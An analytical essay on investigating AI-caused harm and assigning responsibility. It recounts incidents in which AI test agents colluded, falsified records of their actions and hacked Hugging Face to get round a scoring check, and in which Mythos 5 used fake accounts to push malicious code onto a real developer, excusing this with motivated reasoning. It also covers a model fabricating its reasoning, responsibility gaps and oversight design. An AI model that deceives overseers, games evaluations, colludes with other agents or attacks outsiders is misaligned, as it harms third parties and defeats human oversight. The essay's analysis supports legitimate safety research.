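2. Run the model on a prompt and record which features are active. Add an error term for whatever the substitute gets wrong, so that the total matches the original model.
3. Calculate how strongly each feature affects later features and the output, then remove the weak links.
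4. Suppress or swap features in the original model to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The third step is simple because the researchers hold the model's attention fixed, meaning how much it draws on each earlier word. The input to a feature t is then a sum:

hₜ = Σ aₛwₛₜ + eₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of an earlier feature s, wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t, and eₜ collects the errors and constants. Feature s contributes aₛwₛₜ to t.

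*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which led it to answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento".

They also found the model giving a false account of its reasoning. They asked it to do a calculation that included a cosine it could not compute, and mentioned that they had got 4. It wrote down a value for the cosine that made the answer 4, as if it had calculated that value. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer.

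But the graphs leave a lot unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues' best substitute for a small test model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time when run without the error terms. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Each graph covers one word of output, while an agent may read and write millions of words.

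For long runs, investigators must use coarser measurements. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal measurements indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. In the incident where Mythos 5 attacked real systems, Anthropic says only that such measurements "weakly suggested" a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state.

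### Back to the training data

Once investigators know what swayed a model, they may still want to know how it acquired that tendency, since the developer's own decisions lie in its training. One method, the influence function, estimates how an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more:

influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L(z, θ) is the model's error on the training example z, and f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of a harmful action. Each ∇ measures how much the quantity after it changes when the parameters change slightly. H describes the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the parameters would move. A positive result means the example made the action more likely.

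Influence functions resemble a but-for test that doesn't require retraining the model, but they estimate the effect of slightly changing a training example's weight, not of removing the example. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied an approximation of the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that typical behaviour did not come from a handful of passages, so investigators will rarely be able to trace a decision to one document.

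The data that influenced a decision may not look relevant to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model, which lacked the preference, on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent, although the lists never mentioned owls.

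Developers can also compare models at different stages of training. Anthropic searched its models and training data, going back to the Claude 4 series, for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It found examples of the reasoning in runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, but they did not become more common during training. Adding more training on good conduct reduced the bias in a separate test. That result helps developers repair the model, but it does not show what originally caused the bias.

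### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

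The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, although many transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity.

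METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI's software scored them, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, and they had already found a way to produce the expected answers. But they believed the software would also check how they got those answers. The attack grew out of joint projects to get around this check, which agents discussed at length in their messages and reasoning.

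As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Someone who studied only the real scoring system would therefore have seen no reason for the attack. Investigators needed the agents' written reasoning to find the false belief that explained their actions. It also showed that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

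There are some grounds for trusting this reasoning. The agents put great effort into falsifying the records of their actions but apparently none into disguising their reasoning, perhaps because they did not expect the scoring software to read it. The messages and the order of events also fit the same explanation. But this evidence comes from one episode, and the investigators could not test the explanation by changing a circumstance. They could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. With access, they might have told new agents that nobody would check how they got their answers, then counted how many still joined an attack.

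There was also so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent of the agents in the incident. These assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an action it described was deceptive. METR could not rule out that some of the assistants lied. The agents in the incident had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. These falsifications were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to notice.

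OpenAI also limited the inquiry. It chose the dates and could remove confidential information from the published text, though the investigators said they had noted any important removals. The investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training. A researcher said OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in some situations. This might explain why they helped, but nobody outside the company has tested it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, and expects that this could take weeks or months.

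### Mythos 5 and the real developer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could do what METR could not. During one of its hacking tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose developer was not involved in the test, and used fake accounts to pressure the developer. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

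The model had described the developer in its reasoning as part of the simulation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute still could not say when the model had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by editing the summary that the model relies on when a run becomes too long for it to hold in full. They took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model whether the attack would harm anyone.

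After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it carried on attacking in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. Anthropic did its own replays, with results reported in Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Together, the two sets of replays show how much the timing and the content of a warning matter:

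| Team | Starting point | Change | Runs with an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before the attack | None | 83 |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Warning that real people could come to harm | 13 |
| Anthropic | During the attack | None | 98 |
| Anthropic | During the attack | Clear evidence that the developers were real | 95 |
| AISI | Just before submitting the code | 16 statements that the target was real | 100 |
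| AISI | Just before submitting the code | The same, plus an instruction not to attack | 12 |

An early warning prevented most attacks, but similar information had almost no effect once the model had committed to the plan. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and attributes it to progress notes in which the model treated the plan as already validated. An investigator who restarted the model at only one of these points would have reached the wrong conclusion about whether warnings work.

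The instruction not to attack reduced attacks by 88 percentage points. Du and Chen's rule for replays, with the settings from their test for a 10-point effect, requires a reduction of at least 69 points for 25 runs of each version, so this result is very unlikely to be chance. The model still attacked in three of the 25 runs despite the instruction, which is troubling.

These results make it doubtful that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the developer was simulated, but they do not rule this out, because the researchers changed the evidence the model had, not its conclusion. The model may have identified the developer as real when asked, but still treated him as simulated while working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good conduct may work less well during long, difficult tasks than in answers to direct questions.

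### Excuses that all point one way

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's arguments that the developer was simulated, and identified 15 kinds of bad argument. The most common was that the developer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Every bad argument favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable models from the same company. The researchers call this motivated reasoning.

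The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer really was human, and a model that was merely careless about telling real people from simulated ones would also have made mistakes in that direction. A better test would include cases where the convenient conclusion was that someone was real. Results from another attack by Mythos 5 partly fill this gap. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, without the task, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly when its answer didn't affect a task.

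A model's reasons matter because two models can behave alike for different reasons, then act differently when conditions change. In a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it had stopped because of practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. If those are the real reasons they stopped, GPT-5.5 is more likely than Opus 5.5 to attack when the obstacles disappear.

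Newer Anthropic models attacked far less. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models held back because they recognised a test. The newer models considered that they might be in a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. More replays of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right, because the replay itself prompts the suspicion.

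The model's reasons are also only part of the explanation. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. XenoSpectrum adds that some tasks contained mistakes, so the instructions ruled out the network route the models needed for the intended solution. People made those decisions, and investigators could trace them without knowing how Mythos 5 reasons.

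### Courts and human motives

Investigators can't observe a person's reasoning directly either, and people are often wrong about their own motives. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Courts still routinely judge intent by comparing what people say with what they did, what they knew and what they stood to gain, and they often don't need to establish a motive to find negligence. It may therefore be unreasonable to demand a full account of a model's computation before drawing conclusions about its conduct.

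METR's inquiry shows that this approach can work for models too. But judges and jurors also rely on their experience of how people think, and that experience may mislead them about a model. If a person says an act will harm someone and then does it, the statement is strong evidence of intent. Mythos 5 gave its answers and made its attacks in separate runs, so inferring intent from the answers would mean assuming that whatever produced them was also active during the attacks.

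Investigators can partly make up for this by running a model again from the moment before its decision and changing what it knew, which no court can do with a driver after a crash. AISI ran 225 such replays for each of ten models. The replays show how often a model makes a decision under given conditions, which is more than anyone can usually learn about a defendant. This works only if the developer keeps the model and lets investigators use it. OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had just attacked another company, but investigators could still have learned a lot from running it in isolation.

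## Who is responsible when no person made the decision?

Nobody at Anthropic or the UK AI Security Institute chose to attack the developer whose software project Mythos 5 tried to infect. Even a full explanation of why the model did this would not settle who, if anyone, is responsible. Some philosophers think that in such cases it is possible that no one is. They call this a responsibility gap, where blame for a harm seems fitting but no person meets the conditions for it.

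### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with responsibility for harm caused by ordinary products. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, we hold the user responsible, because people know what candles do. If the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. An operating manual transfers control to the user by describing how the machine will behave, and the user takes on responsibility along with that control.

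A machine that learns while in use does not fit this pattern. Suppose an elevator adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Nobody gave a wrong command. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the elevator had changed its own settings. The manufacturer also can't remove all such errors, because the elevator learns by trial and error.

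The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could foresee it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack this control and foresight for some of its actions.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm that those actions cause.

Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, we don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss. Matthias worries that such cases will become common, because we can't realistically give up learning machines.

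The argument applies to fewer accidents than it might seem to. In Tempe, people wrote the rule that discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions and added the one-second braking delay. They controlled both and could have foreseen the danger. Mythos 5 fits the argument better. Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning in use, but training before release can also produce behaviour nobody specified.

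### A robot's war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applied the argument to weapons. An autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and are clearly surrendering. It has not mistaken them for anyone else. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but here each candidate for blame seems to have an excuse:

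- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. Also, the more it learns from experience, the less its choices reflect their work. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer took a risk by sending the aircraft, as an officer does when firing artillery that may miss. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders do not determine whom it attacks.
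- Responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and it is hard to see how anyone could punish a machine.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Requiring a person to approve every strike would avoid the problem for a while, but air combat may become too fast for human decisions, and armies would then have a strong incentive to drop the requirement.

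The excuse for the officer is the weakest of the three. Sparrow concedes that if "autonomous" means only "unpredictable", the weapon may be similar enough to artillery that the officer remains responsible. So the gap requires a weapon autonomous enough to relieve the officer of responsibility but not enough to bear it. Sparrow expects even very advanced machines to fall into this grey area. Someone who thinks current weapons are merely unpredictable has no reason to excuse the officer.

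### Many hands

Responsibility gaps can also arise without learning machines. In large organisations, so many people may contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in 1980. Porter and colleagues regard AI as a severe case because so many people influence what a system does.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of a partly automated car. Besides the driver, those involved may include a manufacturer, a supplier of digital systems, a machine-learning company, other drivers whose data the software learned from, and several public agencies. Any of them might contribute to a crash and still have a good excuse, because none could predict how their contributions would combine.

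Sometimes, though, the only problem is that outsiders can't tell who was responsible, as with Uber's braking delay. Better records would solve that problem, but they wouldn't help in the case of the two programmers whose changes left a shop displaying the wrong price, because each had acted reasonably.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the original argument runs several problems together. They separate four:

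| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own decision to others | A doctor cannot explain a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A government agency relies on a private company's software |
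| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and can act on it | Engineers consider only the technical benefits of their work |

No single remedy will close all four gaps. A law that makes manufacturers pay for crashes does not help the doctor's patient, and software that explains its diagnoses does not make its engineers more careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing machines together with the organisations around them, so that the whole system responds to relevant human reasons and requires of people only what they can do. Uber's arrangement would fail this test because it relied on one person to watch a machine that rarely went wrong.

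### Is there really a gap?

Several philosophers reject one of the premises or deny that the conclusion matters. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) call the focus on control and knowledge a red herring, because people also have limited control over, and knowledge of, their own behaviour. The shoppers who unknowingly chose stockings by their position are an example. If responsibility required full knowledge and control, people would be responsible for very little, with or without machines. This counts against a strict reading of the first premise.

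Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, dispute the second premise. On their view, either a harm is blameless or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for it. They think the important question is whether the machine's risk was morally acceptable.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, explains part of the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility to people, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame, then blame was never appropriate and nothing is missing. Tigard also suggests that some kinds of responsibility might apply to machines, which would weaken the third premise. The dilemma may settle the philosophical question, but the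 victim is still injured and nobody answers for it.

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps exist but doubts that they have to be a problem. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne replies that this makes no sense because a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is by definition something that ought to trouble us. At most, this shows that Königs should use a different word. A better reply is that these gaps can do harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect people who can escape blame to take less care, and victims to have less chance of compensation.

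Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even when their builders take every reasonable precaution. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept similar failures in robots if the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. But as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, engineers largely know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, while people disagree about what is reasonable for AI.

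### The decision to deploy

A more practical reply is that people can be responsible for a harm without foreseeing that particular harm. Someone decided to put an unpredictable machine where it could hurt people, and could foresee harm of that kind. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegating a decision to a machine does not make a person less responsible for it. In an example Danaher adapts from Di Nucci, hospital managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments. If the result is bad, they are as responsible as if they had divided the money themselves.

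This works well for Mythos 5. AISI decided to run it with internet access and without its usual safeguards. The risk that it would attack someone outside the test was foreseeable from that decision, even without predicting which developer it would target. Matthias similarly concedes that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

But deployment can be the right decision. Suppose a city replaces cars that kill ten people a year with driverless cars that kill two. The officials who approved the change have to be able to explain it, but it would be strange to blame them for the two deaths. If the manufacturer was careful too, there may be nobody to blame, although a rule of liability without fault could still compensate the families. The reply therefore shows that someone has to explain the decision, but not that anyone deserves blame for the harm.

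### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having. A physician who can save only one of two patients fails someone whatever she decides, and she may face guilt and blame for a choice that had no right answer. If she handed the decision to a colleague, the colleague would carry the burden instead. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but people would get this benefit only if they resisted tracing the choice back to a person afterwards.

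The argument applies only to such tragic choices, and only if the machine is reliable. It does not excuse Uber, since no competing duty required the car to keep driving towards Herzberg. Danaher recognises that companies might use machines to disguise their own choices, and wants an open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice. If the machine then causes unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could pay the victims.

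A further difficulty is that someone has to tell the machine how to weigh the competing considerations. Danaher discusses COMPAS, a program that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. Critics accused it of bias against Black defendants, and the debate showed that a program cannot satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. Its designers have to choose between them more explicitly than a judge would. In the hospital, a machine might spare the physician the hard choice, but only because someone else had already made it.

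### Blaming the nearest human

People usually do find someone to blame, often a person who barely controlled the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this pattern. By absorbing the blame, that person protects the system and the companies behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in accounts of the Chernobyl disaster, the crash of Air France flight 447 and the death in Tempe. It quotes Elish on how this can happen in aviation, where the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame if the autopilot does nothing that its certification process counts as a malfunction.

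In March 2019, Arizona prosecutors concluded that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for the death of a pedestrian struck by its self-driving test car in Tempe. A grand jury indicted the car's operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She was the only person the state prosecuted for the death, although she had no say in the software's design, the disabling of Volvo's automatic emergency braking or the decision to put one person in each car.

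But she had more control than the term suggests. She broke a clear rule against using a phone, and an attentive driver would have had time to begin to respond. *Unsafe at any AUC* applies the term whether or not the operator could have helped to prevent the failure. Tempe clearly fits that broad definition, but fitting it doesn't show that the blame was unfair. It seems more accurate to say that she and others each deserved some blame.

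Evidence may also help explain the uneven outcome. Investigators had video of the operator looking down. Prosecuting a manager would have required showing who made a particular decision and what that person knew. Poor records of a company's decisions can therefore make its lowest-ranking employee more likely to take the blame.

### How people divide the blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how people judge such cases. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. One of them drove, and the other was supposed to step in if the driver made a mistake. Participants rated how much each was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. The table gives the average of these ratings, out of 100, in one of the studies. The machine's score combines ratings for the car and its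 manufacturer.

| Events | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The human drove correctly, but the machine steered into the pedestrian | 78 | 24 |
| The machine drove correctly, but the human steered into the pedestrian | 22 | 83 |
| The machine was driving, and neither avoided the pedestrian | 60 | 70 |
| The human was driving, and neither avoided the pedestrian | 49 | 73 |

When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, people blamed either one about equally for it. When both did, they blamed the machine less. A machine driving alone scored 76 for failing to avoid the pedestrian, and its score was at least 16 points lower when a human also failed. People rated the two about equally competent, so perceived competence does not explain the result. In a separate study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, the difference disappeared.

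The Tempe crash and the Tesla crash in Florida both resemble the case in the third row. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might put too little pressure on manufacturers, and suggested that national safety rules may be needed instead. The Florida jury did assign most of the responsibility to the driver, but its large award against Tesla shows that a manufacturer can face a heavy penalty even when it bears the smaller share.

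*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people judged a legal decision made with AI. As the AI's role grew, their average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their rating of the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. Yet *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people hold a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate is an AI than when it is another person. These findings may all be true if giving a machine more of the work reduces the blame on the human, but by less than a human partner would.

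Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of the war crime scenario with either a human or an AI pilot. Participants assigned about the same total moral responsibility to the pilot and the general in both versions, so most people apparently saw no gap. They blamed the AI pilot less than the human pilot, and blamed the general more for sending an AI than for sending a human. They still blamed the general less for the AI's crime than they blamed the human pilot for the same act.

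Participants also assigned the AI a good deal of moral responsibility, although nearly all philosophers in this debate think that is a mistake. Blaming a machine does not compensate anyone or make a manufacturer more careful, and Kneer and Christen warn that companies and armies could encourage such blame to protect themselves.

### Approving without understanding

Companies often try to keep a person responsible by requiring human approval for each of a machine's decisions. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that this fails when there are too many decisions. They consider companies where AI agents write changes to software and an employee approves each one. To be responsible for a decision, someone needs both authority and capacity. Authority is the formal right to make the decision. Capacity is the time, attention and access to evidence needed to understand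 what it does and how it could fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision D takes effect and no person or organisation E has both:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

The machine doesn't have to be unpredictable for this to happen. The reviewer could have understood any one of the changes with enough time.

Suppose the agents produce 300 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take 50 hours. In an eight-hour day without breaks, one reviewer can properly check 48. Approving all 300 in that time would leave an average of 96 seconds for each.

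A reviewer in this position will probably rely on automated test results. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more tests makes the problem worse, because people can read a list of passed tests faster than they can read code, and so look at the code less. The tests may also prove little. In one of Romanchuk and Bondar's examples, a program accepts any report containing the words "tests: pass" without checking that the agent ran any tests. The log shows the same approval whether the reviewer studied the change or glanced at it, so a trace can show who authorised a change but not that anyone understood it. If the change causes harm, the reviewer is in a moral crumple zone, because they had full formal authority over the change but only a minute and a half to review it.

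Romanchuk and Bondar offer an argument but no measurements, and some of their claims need them. They say that above a certain speed, review stops working instead of gradually getting worse. But a reviewer could spend half an hour on each of the ten riskiest changes and still have 37 seconds for each of the others. More tests might also catch simple mistakes and leave the reviewer more time for difficult ones. A company could test this by planting known faults in some changes and counting how many its reviewers catch at different speeds.

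The conclusion also depends on the assumption that agents can always produce more changes than a fixed number of reviewers can check. Seven reviewers could handle 300 changes a day. If output grew tenfold, the company would need 63, which might cancel out much of the saving from using agents.

### Owning the whole batch

Romanchuk and Bondar see three possible solutions. A company can limit the number of changes to what people can check. It can accept liability as an organisation and let the system approve its own changes. Or it can make someone responsible for the results of a whole batch of changes or of the whole system.

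Assigning an owner to a batch of changes helps close the gap in responsibility only if the owner answers for the decision to let agents make changes of this kind with these safeguards. One person can understand that decision and have authority over it, but the owner understands no more about any single change than the reviewer did. In effect, this applies the earlier point about deployment to everyday work.

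The owner can also check a sample. Suppose three of the 300 changes each day are faulty, and the owner examines 20 at random, which takes three hours and 20 minutes. The chance of finding at least one fault is about 19 percent on the first day and 87 percent over ten days. The owner will soon learn that the agents are making mistakes, but about 93 percent of the faulty changes will go undetected in the meantime. That may be acceptable for changes the company can easily reverse, but the company would have to limit the number of payments and data deletions so that people can check each one.

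An owner also needs the power to slow the agents down or stop them. *Don't blame me* (2026), which describes an experiment with 274 people overseeing a simulated drone, recommends designing oversight so that people have the knowledge and influence that moral responsibility requires. Appointing an owner who lacks these only moves the blame to someone more senior. Uber's self-driving division, for example, had a safety manager with no experience in safety work.

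## Does the search for a responsible decision make systems less safe?

Some safety researchers object to searching for a responsible decision at all, whether the blame falls on a reviewer or a manager. They argue that the search usually stops too early, that some harms involve no such decision, and that people who expect blame hide what investigators need to know. If they are right, an organisation could become more dangerous by putting more effort into tracing errors.

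### Where the investigation stops

Investigators can trace Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe to the operator's phone, then to the absence of a second employee, and then to Uber's wish to run more cars. Each explanation is true but raises another question, so the root cause depends on where investigators stop. The NTSB put the operator's inattention first, but another agency could have put Uber's safety culture first on the same evidence.

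The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call the appeal of a single cause "root cause seduction". Finding one cause gives people an illusion of control, and they usually settle on an operator's error or a technical fault. The organisation then corrects that error or fault but not the process that produced it, and has the same accident again.

Investigators can reasonably stop at a cause that somebody can change, so the stopping point need not be arbitrary. But under this rule different people will stop at different causes, because they can change different things. A fleet manager can retrain operators, while a regulator can require two people in every car. A company that investigates its own accident also has a reason to stop before it reaches its directors.

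### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has developed an alternative to the causal chain. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that most safety methods are 50 to 70 years old and assume that accidents begin when a component fails and causes further failures. Software rarely fails in that way. In an accident, it has usually done what its developers intended, in a situation where that was dangerous. Uber's one-second braking delay, for example, worked as designed.

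Leveson's model, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system stays within constraints, such as "the platform never comes down on a person". A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, enforces a constraint by acting on a process. It chooses its actions using a process model, which represents the current state of that process and is kept up to date by feedback. Some controllers supervise others, as when a regulator oversees a company, whose managers oversee its operators. An accident happens when these controls fail to enforce a constraint, which is possible even if every part works as intended.

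Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reanalysed the Tempe crash using 48 reports and found structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural failures. Uber's staff could not halt testing when they noticed a safety problem, and the company could put new software on public roads without first running a defined set of track tests. Combined with the NTSB's findings, these details suggest a control structure roughly like this:

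| Controller | What it controlled | Assumption that proved wrong | Missing control or feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car | The object would stay out of the car's path | The object's earlier positions |
| Operator | The car, in an emergency | The car could manage for a few seconds alone | An alert when the braking delay began |
| Uber's managers | Operators and software | One person would watch the road closely enough | Routine video checks, required track tests, staff power to halt testing |
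| Arizona | Companies testing cars | A person in the driver's seat was enough protection | An application describing the company's safety plans |

Leveson's method for investigating accidents, CAST, starts from the system's control structure. For each controller, investigators ask which constraint it should have enforced, what it did instead, and why that made sense given the information it had. This produces a list of weak controls and the reasons for them.

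Influence in a control structure can run in a circle, with no first link like the one in a causal chain. Operators watch less closely because the software rarely goes wrong. Managers who seldom check the video see few of these lapses, so they feel little pressure to put a second person back in the car. With nobody to correct them, operators watch even less closely. An investigator could start the account at any of these points.

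Leveson also distinguishes three levels of cause. The lowest is the events themselves, such as a collision. The middle level is the conditions that led to them, such as a bad design or an operator who missed something. The highest is systemic factors, such as complacency, production pressure and poor feedback. Correcting systemic factors should prevent more harm because they contribute to many accidents, while events are usually specific to one.

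One of Leveson's examples is the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery in 2005. Alarms and level sensors did not work because the company had put off maintenance. Managers had not acted on serious risks identified in the company's own audits, and they discouraged staff from reporting safety problems. Retraining the operators would not have fixed any of these problems.

It is less clear how much better the new method works in practice. Leveson writes that scientific evaluations are only beginning. The research described in the article compares the approach with HAZOP, which is used to find hazards in a plant before an accident, so it can't show whether CAST leads to better repairs after one. Investigators also have to decide which controllers to include, much as they choose the variables in a formal test of causation. If they leave out the city of Tempe, for example, they will miss its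 misleading brick pattern.

### A harm with no decisive step

An investigation can also fail to find a decisive step because there isn't one. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records can't help here, because the harm can be attributed only to all the participating agents together.

One case they discuss involves shopping agents that all switch to the same seller at once. Suppose 90 households use such agents to buy electricity from three suppliers, A, B and C. Every night, each agent moves its household to the cheapest supplier if that supplier is cheaper than the current one, choosing the first in alphabetical order if there is a tie. Each supplier has bought enough power in advance for 40 households. If it has more than 40, it has to buy the rest at short notice, and it raises its price to 12 cents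 a unit to cover the cost. One day A cuts its price slightly.

| Night | Prices at A, B and C (cents) | Customers of A, B and C after switching |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 10, 10, 10 | 30, 30, 30 |
| 1 | 9.9, 10, 10 | 90, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 12, 10, 10 | 0, 90, 0 |
| 3 | 12, 12, 10 | 0, 0, 90 |
| 4 | 12, 12, 12 | 0, 0, 90 |

After four nights, every household pays a fifth more than it did before the price cut. Each agent found the best price available, and each supplier covered its costs. If one of the 60 households that joined A on the first night had not switched, A would still have had 89 customers. A would have stayed within its limit of 40 only if at least 50 of the 60 had not switched.

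Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, any 50 of those switches together are a cause of A's shortage, and each switch has a degree of responsibility of 1/50. But an engineer cannot use this to decide which agent to repair, since none of them malfunctioned. A's price cut passes the but-for test, but a cut by B or C could have started a similar rush, and treating ordinary competition as a fault would be odd.

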